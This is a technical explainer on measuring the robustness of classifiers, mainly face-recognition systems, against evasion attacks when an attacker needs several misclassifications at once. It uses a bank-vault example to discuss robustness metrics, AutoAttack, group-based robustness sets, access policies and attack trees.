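# Measuring adversarial robustness when an attacker needs several misclassifications at once

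## Evasion attacks and how their success is usually counted

An evasion attack alters an input to a trained machine-learning system, while the system is in use, so that the system misclassifies it. Researchers measure a system's resistance by attacking it on a set of test inputs and counting how often it still classifies them correctly. That count suits an attacker who needs one error, but some attackers need several. *Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank vault that opens only when a face-recognition system recognises three different members of staff. Burglars who pass as only one or two of them get nothing, and a few failed tries may set off an alarm. The bank could infer very little about the burglars' chances from a published robustness score of 75 percent, because of how researchers compute such scores.

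### Classifiers, budgets and access

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph of a face, to one class from a fixed list. A neural network does this by computing a number $z_c(x)$, called a logit, for each class $c$ on input $x$ and outputting the class with the largest logit, $f(x) = \arg\max_c z_c(x)$. To cause any error, an attacker must get some wrong class's logit above the true class's. If the attacker needs a particular wrong class, that class's logit must exceed all the others, which is never easier to achieve and usually harder.

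The perturbation budget limits how far the attacker may change the input. A common budget in image research is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every pixel at once, moving each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A value of 120 may then end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The change $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value and $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Other norms limit the number of pixels changed ($\ell_0$) or the overall size of the change ($\ell_1$, $\ell_2$).

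A burglar standing in front of a camera cannot edit individual pixels. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) conceded in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that per-pixel budgets match real threats poorly, but argued that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. A model that withstands them may still fail under realistic conditions, so a good score at 8/255 is weak evidence that it would withstand a burglar wearing printed spectacle frames, which researchers have already used to impersonate other people to face-recognition systems.

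Access matters as much as budget. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the whole system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and at most submits inputs and reads the outputs. White-box access lets the attacker compute gradients, which show how each logit would move if each pixel changed slightly, and follow them in small steps towards an error. A black-box attacker has to search by trial and error, though NIST reports that recent methods typically need under 1,000 queries. A burglar at a vault door would not get that many tries, but one with a copy of the software, or with a similar model trained as a stand-in, can search at home and save the permitted attempts for the bank. Evaluators usually assume white-box access because a system that withstands an attacker with full knowledge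 also withstands one with less.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and feed the altered inputs back to it with their correct labels. This reduces the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### What the two usual scores count

Take a test set of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$. Untargeted robustness is the share of inputs on which no permitted change causes any error:

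$$R_{\text{unt}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Most papers call the formula's value robust accuracy, and one minus that value the attack success rate. An input that the model gets wrong without any attack counts as a success for the attacker, so the formula gives ordinary accuracy at a budget of zero.

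For targeted robustness the tester picks a wrong class $t_i$ for each input, often at random, and counts the inputs that no permitted change can push into it:

$$R_{\text{tar}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) \ne t_i \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\big].$$

Each term in either sum concerns a single input. Averaging the terms discards the information the vault depends on, namely which successes occurred together.

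Two models can have the same targeted robustness but differ in whether they stop an attacker who needs several misclassifications. Suppose three burglars try to pass as six employees, and a tester tries all 18 pairings. Against model A, each burglar can pass only as employees 1, 2 and 3. Against model B, the first burglar can pass as all six employees, the second as three of them, and the third as none. The attack succeeds in 9 of 18 pairings against each model, so both have a targeted robustness of 50 percent. If three people must stand before the camera together, the burglars can open the vault that uses model A but not the one that uses model B. If the bank lets one person come back under another name, the first burglar can open model B's vault alone. Lin and colleagues also found real models that have similar scores on the usual measures but differ widely when tested against the attacker's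 actual goal, which they write as sets of required misclassifications.

Untargeted robustness also counts against the model errors that are useless to the burglars, such as mistaking one of them for another. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, separated "error-specific" attacks, which need one chosen wrong class, from "error-generic" ones, which accept any. (They kept the word "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users, so "targeted attack" may mean something else in older papers.) Carlini and colleagues (2019) advised evaluators to state the attacker's goal first, and noted that sometimes only certain pairs of true class and output class matter. For example, a maker of malware detectors cares when a malicious program passes as benign but may not care about the reverse. This advice narrows the list of errors worth counting, but evaluators who follow it still count errors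 one input at a time.

### When the system recognises people

Face recognition has some terms of its own because most deployed systems compare images instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. In verification, a person claims an identity, and the system accepts or rejects the claim by comparing the live image with the stored image for that identity. In identification, the person claims no identity, and the system searches everyone enrolled for a match. In both cases, the system declares a match when a similarity score reaches the match threshold.

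The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so neither means much without the other. The burglars are attempting impersonation, so they need false matches, whereas someone hiding from a watchlist needs a false non-match.

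An impostor has more chances to match when a system searches all employees than when it checks one claimed identity. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a stranger who claims to be a particular employee gets through once in 10,000 tries on average. If the system searches 200 employees at the same threshold, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that the stranger matches at least one of them is $1 - 0.9999^{200}$, or about 2 percent. This matters a good deal for a vault that accepts any three employees, because the burglars don't need to match particular ones.

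A low false match rate also does not limit what an attacker can do. Testers usually estimate it from pairs of people who made no effort to resemble each other, and random testing is bad at finding the rare failures that an attacker searches for deliberately. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the fault.

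### Why a measured score is only an upper limit

Both formulas above contain "for every", but nobody can try every permitted change to an image. Testers instead run an attack, which returns one candidate change per input, and check whether that change works. An input that withstands every permitted change also withstands the candidate, but the attack may miss a change that would have worked. The measured score therefore can't be lower than the true one, apart from sampling error in the choice of test inputs, and a better attack can only lower it.

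AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one of more than 50 defended models, often by over ten percentage points, according to the review in *Auto-ART* (2026). Carlini, Rando and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025). A frequent cause of such overestimates is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradients flat or misleading. An attack that follows them then fails, even though changes that cause misclassification still exist within the budget. A tester can find these changes by adapting the attack to the defence or using one that needs no gradients.

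Sometimes the testing software is at fault. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit on computation and found programming errors in several. They scored each implementation by its "optimality", which is 100 percent if, for every input, it found a successful change as small as the smallest found by any attack in the comparison. A follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), reports that APGD, a widely used attack, scored 90.9 percent on a standard image set in one software library and 26 percent in another. A bank that tested its face-recognition system with the second library would overestimate the system's robustness and have no sign of the error.

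Testing with a weak attack underestimates the attacker's chance of success by a larger proportion when the goal needs several successes. Suppose burglars need three impersonations to succeed, each with a true chance of 60 percent, and a mediocre attack puts that chance at 50 percent. If the impersonations are independent, the tester estimates the burglars' overall chance at 12.5 percent when it is really 21.6 percent. The estimate is too low by a sixth for each impersonation and by more than two fifths for all three together.

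### How evaluators run the tests now

AutoAttack is still the common standard, mostly through RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose main table is headed "CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ = 8/255, untargeted attack". CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists AutoAttack's four attacks: two versions of APGD, which follows gradients and adjusts its own step size; FAB, which searches for the nearest point where the output changes; and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so offers some protection against masking. An input counts as robust only if all four fail. The leaderboard also accepts attacks tailored to a single model when they lower that model's score.

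*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results for 98 models from this table. Their robust accuracy averages 53.44 percent. The highest is 75.28 percent, for a model with 93.6 percent accuracy on unaltered images. That model misclassifies nearly 25 percent of images under attack, but about 6 points of that are mistakes it makes without an attack. The bank's supplier might quote a robust accuracy figure like this, which counts any misclassification as a failure and is measured on pictures of animals and vehicles.

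Shortcuts in the attack raise such scores a little. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the attack steps from 100 to 40 to save computation, and its scores were about 0.5 percent above the leaderboard's. That difference is tolerable when every model in a comparison gets the same treatment, but less so when a buyer compares the score with one from a full run.

The more serious complaint in recent work is that robustness is measured at a single budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each input. The sizes of these changes give a curve of robust accuracy at every budget. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking when they changed the budget from the leaderboard's choice. Anyone testing an access system should therefore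 establish what its attackers can physically do before picking a budget, and report the curve around that budget.

Scionis and colleagues also assembled new sets of attacks, choosing the members and dividing a fixed amount of computation among them to come as close as possible to the best result of the whole pool. They tested these sets on 13 models not used in the selection. The largest version matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 under $\ell_1$, on 12 under $\ell_2$ and on 10 under the per-pixel norm. Little was left to gain under the per-pixel norm, since AutoAttack already exceeded 98 percent optimality on every model they tested. That is reassuring about the standard test for the question it was built to answer, although "optimal" here means the best of the attacks in their pool, and a stronger one may yet appear.

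Evaluation reports can count a "targeted" attack as successful even when it misses its target. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are targeted, and Scionis and colleagues run targeted versions against the nine wrong classes to which the model gives the highest scores. In their tests, the target only guides the search. If the attack aims at "lorry" and the model outputs "ship", they record a success, which is correct when measuring untargeted robustness. But a burglar who tries to pass as the head cashier and is classified as another burglar has failed, so a bank cannot use the success rate from such tests as the rate at which attackers reach the identity they want.

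## Writing the attacker's goal as sets of required misclassifications

To measure the burglars' chance of opening the vault, we first have to state which combinations of misclassifications would open it. Lin and colleagues list these combinations as sets, and the attacker wins by achieving every misclassification in at least one set. The list is part of an "experiment" of the kind cryptographers use to define security, a fixed procedure that outputs 1 if the attacker wins and 0 otherwise. Group-based robustness is the probability that it outputs 0.

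### The experiment step by step

The evaluator fixes five things, all of which the attacker knows:

- the true classifier $y$, which gives the correct class of every input;
- the attacked classifier $f$, which is the system under test and may behave randomly;
- a sampler $G$, which draws the set $X$ of inputs the attacker has to work with, such as one photograph of each burglar;
- a closeness test $\Pi$, where $\Pi(x,x')=1$ means that the changed input $x'$ is within the perturbation budget around $x$;
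- the family $\mathcal{I} = \{I_1,\dots,I_m\}$, in which each $I_i$ is a set of pairs $(s,t)$ of a source class and a target class.

(In the paper, $f$ stands for the true classifier and $\tilde f$ for the attacked one.) The experiment then has four steps:

1. The sampler draws $X$.
2. The attacker receives $X$ and returns a set $R$ of pairs $(x,x')$, each an original input with its changed version.
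3. The evaluator runs the attacked classifier on the changed inputs and records what the attacker achieved: $\tilde I = \{(y(x), f(x')) : (x,x') \in R\}$.
4. The result is 1 if $\tilde I$ is one of the sets in $\mathcal{I}$, every $x$ comes from $X$ and every $x'$ passes the closeness test. Otherwise it is 0.

Suppose three burglars $b_1, b_2, b_3$ face a vault that any three of ten employees $e_1,\dots,e_{10}$ can open together. The attacker returns one altered photograph of each burglar, and the system outputs $e_4$, $e_7$ and $e_2$. The achieved set is $\{(b_1,e_4),(b_2,e_7),(b_3,e_2)\}$. The family contains that set, so the result is 1. If the system had identified $b_3$ as $b_1$, the achieved set would include the pair $(b_3,b_1)$, which does not help open the vault, and the result would be 0.

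The attacker's advantage and the system's group-based robustness are the probabilities of the two results:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(A) = P(\text{result}=1), \qquad \mathrm{Rob}(A) = P(\text{result}=0) = 1-\mathrm{Adv}(A).$$

The randomness comes from the draw of inputs, the attacked classifier and the attacker's method. If the vault's robustness is 0.9, the burglars fail on nine out of ten draws of photographs. Both quantities depend on the attacker $A$, so a measured robustness is only an upper limit, as the usual scores are. Errors the system makes without an attack also count, because the attacker may return an input unchanged.

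### Encoding goals, from any error to the bank vault

Untargeted and targeted robustness are special cases of this definition. For an attacker who is content with any error, each possible misclassification forms a set of its own:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{any}} = \{\{(s,t)\} : s,t \in Y,\ t \ne s\},$$

where $Y$ is the set of all classes. GTSRB, a German collection of traffic-sign photographs, has 43 classes, which gives 43 × 42 = 1,806 sets of one pair each. If the attacker instead needs one chosen target $t_s$ for each source class $s$, only 43 sets remain:

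$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{chosen}} = \{\{(s,t_s)\} : s \in Y\}.$$

The slides for Lin and colleagues' conference talk describe 50 students who want unreleased answers that only 10 instructors can open. A student gains by passing as any instructor and gains nothing by passing as another student. With $S$ for the students and $T$ for the instructors, the family is

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{students}} = \{\{(s,t)\} : s \in S,\ t \in T\}.$$

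The students' goal has 500 sets, while 60 people allow 60 × 59 = 3,540 different errors. About 86 percent of the kinds of error that would lower the system's untargeted robustness therefore would not help the students.

Sometimes the useful targets depend on the source. An attacker who wants cars to brake suddenly could alter a speed-limit sign, or a sign that ends a limit, so that a car reads it as an order to stop at once (stop, no entry or no vehicles) or as a limit no more than half the true one. A 20 km/h sign has only the three stopping signs as useful targets. A 60 sign also has 20 and 30, and a 120 sign has 20, 30, 50 and 60, making seven in all. Writing $T_s$ for the useful targets of sign $s$ gives

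$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{signs}} = \{\{(s,t)\} : s \in S,\ t \in T_s\}.$$

All of these are any-of goals, because every set contains a single pair. The vault needs sets of three:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{vault}} = \{\{(s_1,t_1),(s_2,t_2),(s_3,t_3)\} : s_1,s_2,s_3 \in S;\ t_1,t_2,t_3 \in T \text{ distinct}\}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of burglars and $T$ is the set of employees. The three targets must differ because opening the vault requires three different employees. The sources may coincide only if the bank's procedure lets a burglar come back under another name.

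A family of sets is an OR of ANDs. If $[s \to t]$ means that the attacker gets an input of class $s$ classified as $t$, then

$$\text{success} = \bigvee_{i=1}^{m}\ \bigwedge_{(s,t)\in I_i} [s \to t].$$

The large $\wedge$ means that every pair in a set must succeed, and the large $\vee$ means that this must happen for at least one set. Each set in the vault's family is an all-of goal, and the burglars can choose which one to pursue.

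The sampler determines how many people get to try, and this can change the answer as much as the family does. For any-of goals, Lin and colleagues draw one input at a time. For the students, this gives the chance that one randomly chosen student fails. A college probably wants the chance that all 50 fail, so its sampler should draw a photograph of every student. For the vault, if three burglars have to stand before the camera together, drawing one photograph would be wrong because no attacker could complete a set from one person's photograph, and every system would score 100 percent. Lin and colleagues therefore draw one photograph of each burglar when they test this goal.

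### Corrections to the printed experiment

Lin and colleagues explain that a changed input must keep its true class, so an altered photograph of a burglar must still show that burglar, but their experiment as printed doesn't test for this. If the closeness test were loose, the attacker could submit a genuine photograph of an employee as the "changed" version of a burglar's, and would win even though the system classified it correctly. The omission does little harm with a budget of 8/255, because so small a change will hardly ever turn one person's face into another's. It matters more for the text classifier that Lin and colleagues also test, which rates sentences on a five-step scale from "very negative" to "very positive", because rewording a sentence can change its real meaning along with the system's rating. An evaluator should add the condition $y(x')=y(x)$ and, where the budget doesn't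 guarantee that the true class stays the same, ask people to label a sample of the changed inputs.

The printed experiment also requires the achieved set to match a set in the family exactly, whereas the explanation asks only that the attacker achieve every pair in one of them. Suppose four burglars pass as four employees. The achieved set has four pairs, the family lists only sets of three, and the burglars lose even though three of them would have opened the vault. An attacker who can predict the system's output avoids this by leaving out the surplus photograph. One who faces a randomised system, or has no copy of it to practise on, cannot tell which of the four to leave out. If extra people do no harm at the real vault, the evaluator should accept any achieved set that contains a set from the family. With both corrections, the result is 1 when

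$$\exists\, i:\ I_i \subseteq \tilde I \quad\text{and}\quad \forall (x,x')\in R:\ x\in X,\ \Pi(x,x')=1,\ y(x')=y(x).$$

An attacker who can predict the output can skip every attempt that would fail. The experiment therefore doesn't cover the alarm that goes off after a few failed tries. An evaluator who cares about the alarm has to limit the size of $R$. If each person gets only one attempt, $R$ may contain only one changed version of each input.

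Lin and colleagues describe each of the vault's sets as a surjective function from burglars to employees, so every burglar in the set has exactly one target and every required employee has at least one burglar. This definition suits a system that must recognise three people at the same moment, but they also test a system that takes one face at a time and lets the same burglar return. In that system, $\{(b_1,e_1),(b_1,e_2),(b_2,e_3)\}$ opens the vault, but it is not a function from burglars to employees because $b_1$ has two targets. Defining each set as a function from employees to burglars solves this problem. Each set then assigns one burglar to each of the three employees, and a ban on reuse means that no burglar appears twice.

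### Reading the family off an access policy

The access policy determines which groups of employees can open the vault. Cryptographers have a compact way of listing such groups, which comes from their work on secret sharing. In secret sharing, a dealer distributes shares of a secret so that only authorised groups can reconstruct it (Beimel, 2011, *Secret-sharing schemes*). An authorised group can still reconstruct the secret after more people join, since it can ignore the extra shares. Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* therefore describes a whole scheme by its minimal authorised sets, which are the authorised groups that contain no smaller authorised group.

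If any three of ten employees can open the vault, 968 groups of three or more can open it, but only the $\binom{10}{3} = 120$ groups of exactly three are minimal. For each minimal group, the evaluator adds to the family every way the burglars can pose as its members. Three burglars can pose as three given employees in $3^3 = 27$ ways if one burglar may pose as several, and in $3! = 6$ ways if not, so the family has 3,240 sets in the first case and 720 in the second. Each set contains three of the same 30 pairs of burglar and employee, so for each draw of photographs the evaluator can attack the 30 pairs and then check for which sets all three attacks succeeded.

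The next table gives the counts for several policies at a bank with ten employees (two managers and eight clerks) facing three burglars.

| Who can open the vault | Minimal authorised sets | Sets in the family, with reuse | Sets in the family, without reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one employee | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Any two employees | 45 | 405 | 270 |
| Any three employees | 120 | 3,240 | 720 |
| Any three, including at least one manager | 64 | 1,728 | 384 |
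| One manager or two clerks | 30 | 258 | 174 |

Lin and colleagues also test a rule that at least one approving employee must be a manager. (They write that they drew the managers from $S$, their symbol for the attackers, but they must mean $T$.) Their simulated burglars impersonate whichever employees they can until they need only one more approval. If they have not yet impersonated a manager, they then try only managers.

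Larger organisations seldom write policies person by person. In role-based access control, permissions belong to roles such as "cashier", and people acquire them by holding a role. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) proposed this approach as better suited to non-military organisations than the discretionary controls then in use. Lin and colleagues cite a description of Dresdner Bank, which sorted 50,659 employees into about 1,300 roles. If any three of those employees could open a vault, there would be about 22 trillion minimal authorised sets. An evaluator there would write the family as a rule about roles and have a program check whether a given group of identities satisfies it.

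The vault's three-person requirement is an example of separation of duty, the principle that no one person should be able to complete a sensitive task alone. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, define the general form: if a task needs $n$ permissions, no group of $k-1$ people may together hold all of them. Setting $k=2$ gives the "two-man rule" of banks and armies. Their example, taken from Clark and Wilson's 1987 work on commercial security, is a purchase with four steps: ordering the goods, recording the invoice, checking the delivery and authorising payment. The company wants at least three people involved, and the person who orders the goods must not also authorise payment.

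Li and colleagues then add employees to this example. Alice holds roles in the warehouse and in finance, so she can check deliveries and authorise payments. Bob, who works in accounting and quality control, can record invoices and place orders, and Carl, an engineer, can only place orders. Together, Alice and Bob can carry out all four steps, which breaks the three-person rule. If staff log in by face recognition, an attacker needs only two impersonations to push through a false purchase. An evaluator therefore has to derive the minimal sets from the permissions that people actually hold, because copying "three people" from the written policy would overestimate the system's robustness.

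Li and colleagues proved that checking those permissions is coNP-complete, so it is computationally hard in general. But the running time of a simple search grows exponentially only in $k$, and most rules involve few people. To check a three-person rule for ten employees, the evaluator tests whether any of the 45 possible pairs can complete the task.

What an attacker needs also depends on how the system enforces the rule. Under dynamic enforcement, the system records who has done each step of a purchase and refuses any further step that would break the rule. Under static enforcement, it keeps no such record and relies on how managers assign permissions. Li and colleagues point out that, under static enforcement, Bob could place an order, lose the permission to order, gain the permission to pay, and pay for the order he placed. They also warn that a common rule, which the US standard for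 role-based access control calls dynamic separation of duty, only stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same session. The user can log out, log in again and activate the other role. An attacker who can repeatedly pass as one such employee may need no other identity.

Genuine employees can also make the set of required misclassifications smaller. If a warehouse clerk routinely confirms deliveries without looking closely, the attacker needs misclassifications only at the remaining steps. If a corrupt manager approves in person, the attacker needs one fewer impersonation.

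Policies in ordinary language are often ambiguous. In *Beyond Separation of Duty*, Li and Wang devised an algebra that defines each policy as the set of all groups of people that satisfy it. They write "a manager or two different clerks" as $\text{Manager} \sqcup (\text{Clerk} \otimes \text{Clerk})$. The symbol $\otimes$ requires different people, while $\odot$ lets one person fill both positions. "A manager and a clerk" could therefore mean $\text{Manager} \otimes \text{Clerk}$ or $\text{Manager} \odot \text{Clerk}$. If it means the second and some employee holds both roles, the attacker only needs to pass as that one employee.

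Li and Wang find three meanings in "the task requires two accountants". It can mean that the group must consist of exactly two accountants, that it must include two accountants but may also include anyone else, or that it must consist of two or more accountants and no one else. Minimal sets fully describe the policy only when anyone else may join. If the group must be exactly two accountants, a third burglar spoils the attempt even when the system classifies all three as accountants. If any number of accountants above one is allowed but no one else is, the third burglar spoils it unless the system classifies that burglar as an accountant too. For these two policies, the evaluator should list every permitted group and keep the exact match used in the printed experiment.

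An evaluator usually can't tell from an access policy about employees whether one burglar could pose as two of them. That depends on whether the cameras must see everyone at once or can check people one at a time, so the evaluator has to inspect the installation.

### Comparison with attack trees

Security engineers often draw an attacker's options as an attack tree. The root is the goal, and the nodes below it are ways of reaching it or steps toward it. An OR node succeeds if any of its children does, and an AND node succeeds only if all of them do. As an attack tree, the vault's family has an OR at the root, an AND for each set, and single misclassifications as leaves.

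Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, adapted attack trees to evasion attacks. In one scenario, an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign. To succeed, the attacker must obtain information about the model and place the stickers, and at least one available method of designing stickers must fool the classifier. Yamaguchi and Aoki calculate two numbers from the leaves of the tree upwards. For the probability of success, they multiply the probabilities of steps that must all succeed, take the highest probability among alternative methods, and combine the scenarios in a weighted sum. For the smallest number of queries a black-box attacker needs, they add the queries for each required step and take the minimum among alternatives.

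Their tree for a road-sign classifier has 68 nodes and gives an attack probability of 0.0000539 and a minimum of 215 queries. The probability depends heavily on assumptions, including a value between 0.01 and 0.1 for each practical step, so it is a poor guide to how often real attacks would succeed. It is more useful for comparing defences. On a classifier of clothing images, adversarial training raised the calculated probability from 0.00105 to 0.00158, because one query-based method worked better against the retrained model. Limiting queries cut the probability to about 1/37 of its original value.

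Yamaguchi and Aoki's trees use AND nodes to join the practical steps behind one misclassification, while the vault's tree uses them to join several misclassifications. An evaluator can do both in one tree by placing the practical steps beneath each misclassification. The same tree can include routes that involve no classifier, such as stealing a key. A family of misclassifications leaves these routes out.

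The usual arithmetic for trees works badly on the vault, though. With three burglars, ten employees and reuse, each pair of burglar and employee appears in 324 of the 3,240 branches. Adding up the branches as if they were unrelated would count the same success many times, and taking only the best branch would ignore the other ways in. The rule for queries works better, because the attacker can add up the attempts needed for three impersonations and look for the set with the smallest total.

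### Common mistakes

The most dangerous mistake is to leave out an authorised set. Adding a set to a family never lowers the attacker's advantage, so an incomplete family can overstate robustness but can't understate it. People tend to forget exceptions, such as a head of security who can open the vault alone in an emergency, a night rule that requires two people instead of three, or a former employee whose face is still enrolled. An emergency override adds only three sets to the 3,240, one for each burglar, but each requires one impersonation instead of three and may well be the easiest way in.

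Listing misclassifications that don't help the attacker makes the robustness figure too low. The worst case is to split the vault's sets into their 30 burglar-employee pairs and treat each pair as its own set. The test then measures how often any burglar passes as any employee, and the bank may pay for a defence against an attack that would not open its vault.

Some testers fix the pairings in advance and try only the first burglar as the first employee, the second as the second and the third as the third. This covers just one of 720 possible sets of pairings, even if each burglar must impersonate a different employee. Real burglars would choose the pairings that work best.

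A correct family can also go out of date. Li and colleagues note that constraints that enforce a separation-of-duty policy may stop doing so when the permissions attached to roles change, and the same changes alter the minimal authorised sets. The evaluator should derive the family again whenever these permissions change or the bank enrols or removes staff.

Li and Wang suggest testing a policy by choosing some groups that should be able to do the task and some that should not, then checking whether the policy gives the right answer for each. An evaluator can test a family the same way, by asking selected groups of real employees to try to open the vault. If two employees can open a vault that supposedly needs three, the family is missing a set.

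## When the usual robustness scores can stand in for the goal

Measuring group-based robustness requires a new set of attacks for each goal, whereas leaderboards and suppliers already publish untargeted scores. A published score is sometimes enough to judge a system. When it is enough depends on how the scores are ordered, which is fixed for a single input, and on how averaging affects that order.

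### The order that holds for one input

Take a photograph $x$ of one burglar, whose class is $s$, and let $T_s$ be the set of target classes that would help. Let $a_t(x)$ be 1 if some permitted change makes the system output class $t$, and 0 if none does. Define $a_{T_s}(x)$ in the same way for an output anywhere in $T_s$, and $a_{\text{any}}(x)$ for any wrong output. A change that makes the burglar pass as the head cashier also makes the burglar pass as an employee, and passing as an employee is an error. For every $t$ in $T_s$, therefore,

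$$a_t(x) \;\le\; a_{T_s}(x) \;\le\; a_{\text{any}}(x).$$

Robustness is one minus attack success, so robustness scores fall in the opposite order to success scores, and averaging over the same photographs preserves that order. Untargeted robustness on the burglars' photographs is therefore a lower bound on robustness against their any-of goal, and robustness against any one useful target is an upper bound.

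Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved the same order for certified radii, the distances within which no change can cause the stated error, in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*. The radius for one target is at least as large as the radius for a group of targets that includes it, and the group's radius is at least as large as the radius for errors of any kind.

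All this assumes a perfect search, and real attacks can break the order. AutoAttack aims its targeted attacks at only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows images that withstood AutoAttack but not an attack aimed at the class with the 18th or 52nd highest logit. If the attacker wanted that class, the untargeted score would count the image as safe even though the attacker could use it. Lin and colleagues measured group-based robustness by attacking every useful target in turn. No other method should be able to beat this, but on faces an attack on the whole target set, which needed less computation, sometimes succeeded up to 1.21 times as often.

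Estimated radii can also come out in the wrong order. Xin and colleagues tested images of cats and found that the estimated radius for any error was larger than the one for a group of targets in 0.9 percent of cases with one target and 22.1 percent with nine. The group estimate needs a separate bound on each target's probability, and each extra bound reduces precision somewhat. Both estimates are valid lower limits on the group radius, so Xin and colleagues use the larger.

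An evaluator can restore the order among measured scores by pooling the results of all the attacks. If an attack with any aim makes the system misclassify a photograph, the photograph counts as a failure on the untargeted test too.

### Why published averages need not follow it

A published score averages over every class in the test set, but the burglars' goal concerns only photographs of burglars. Suppose 20 of the 100 photographs in a test set show burglars, and an evaluator attacks two models with a perfect search.

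| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Burglars' photographs that can pass as an employee | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Burglars' photographs open to any error | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Other photographs open to any error | 12 of 80 | 30 of 80 |
| Untargeted robustness, all photographs | 80% | 60% |
| Untargeted robustness, burglars only | 60% | 50% |
| Robustness against passing as an employee | 60% | 90% |

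Model A has the better untargeted score but is a much worse choice for the bank. Its robustness against the goal is 20 points below its published score because the other 80 photographs are harder to attack than the burglars', although the order holds for every single photograph. Recomputing the untargeted score on the burglars' photographs alone fixes this and gives a true lower limit on each model's robustness against the goal. Model A still scores higher, however, because most of the errors that burglars can cause in model B are useless to them.

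How much can a published average guarantee? If a share $w$ of the test inputs comes from the attacker's source classes and untargeted robustness over the whole set is $U$, the worst case is that every successful attack falls on those inputs. Robustness against the goal is then at least

$$1 - \frac{1-U}{w}.$$

With $w = 0.2$, a published score of 80 percent guarantees nothing, while a score of 98 percent guarantees at least 90 percent. The best score on the main RobustBench table is 75.28 percent, which guarantees nothing about any single one of the table's ten classes.

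Real models do differ this much between classes. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) breaks down a certified score by true class for 17 CIFAR-10 models. The score averages a provable minimum for the change needed to alter a model's output. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the models. A model listed as Augustin2020 scored 0.488 overall and one listed as Gowal_extra scored 0.480, but on cats they scored 0.218 and 0.288. Augustin2020's overall lead is unreliable because it reverses when the paper recalibrates the score. The gap between classes within Augustin2020 is more convincing, since it scored three times as high on cars as on cats.

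Success rates also differ between target classes. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that attacks on a single network that sorts images into 100 classes succeeded 95.3 percent of the time when the target was "bicycle" and 14.6 percent when it was "road". The average over the five targets tested, 69 percent, greatly overstates the success rate for an attacker who needs "road" and understates it for one who can choose the target.

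Counting errors that are useless to the attacker can also reverse a ranking. When Xin and colleagues counted any error on a chosen class, they could certify 22.3 percent of that class's images for a classifier trained with plain random noise and 17.2 percent for one trained with a method called SmoothMix. When they counted only errors from one source class to one target class, SmoothMix led, 58.0 percent to 50.4 percent. The two models had almost identical ordinary accuracy.

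### The comparison by Lin and colleagues

Lin and colleagues tested how closely the usual scores track group-based robustness, and their largest test used traffic signs. They adversarially trained 100 models for each combination of five network architectures and two budgets, 8/255 per pixel and 0.5 under the $\ell_2$ norm. Each set of 100 models was trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The attacker's goal was the one described earlier, making cars brake suddenly.

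For each combination, they calculated the Pearson correlation between group-based robustness and each of three scores: accuracy without attack, untargeted robustness and targeted robustness. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship. In the text they report that every correlation was between −0.4 and 0.4, but in the chart's caption they say this only of most combinations. At a correlation of 0.4, one score accounts for 16 percent of the variance in the other. In most combinations, group-based robustness also varied more between the 100 models than the usual scores did.

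In the other tests, the researchers kept the model fixed and changed the goal. For faces they used PubFig, a collection of photographs of 60 people, and a model adversarially trained against patches on the face. The model had 98.25 percent accuracy without attack and 45.43 percent untargeted robustness against printed spectacle frames. They drew random groups of 10 to 50 attackers and 10 to 50 victims, with 15 combinations of sizes and five draws per combination. They did the same with 60 random ImageNet classes and two published models, because they could not find or train a good enough defended face recogniser for more than 60 people. On all three models, group-based robustness covered a wide range, and some of the usual scores lay outside it.

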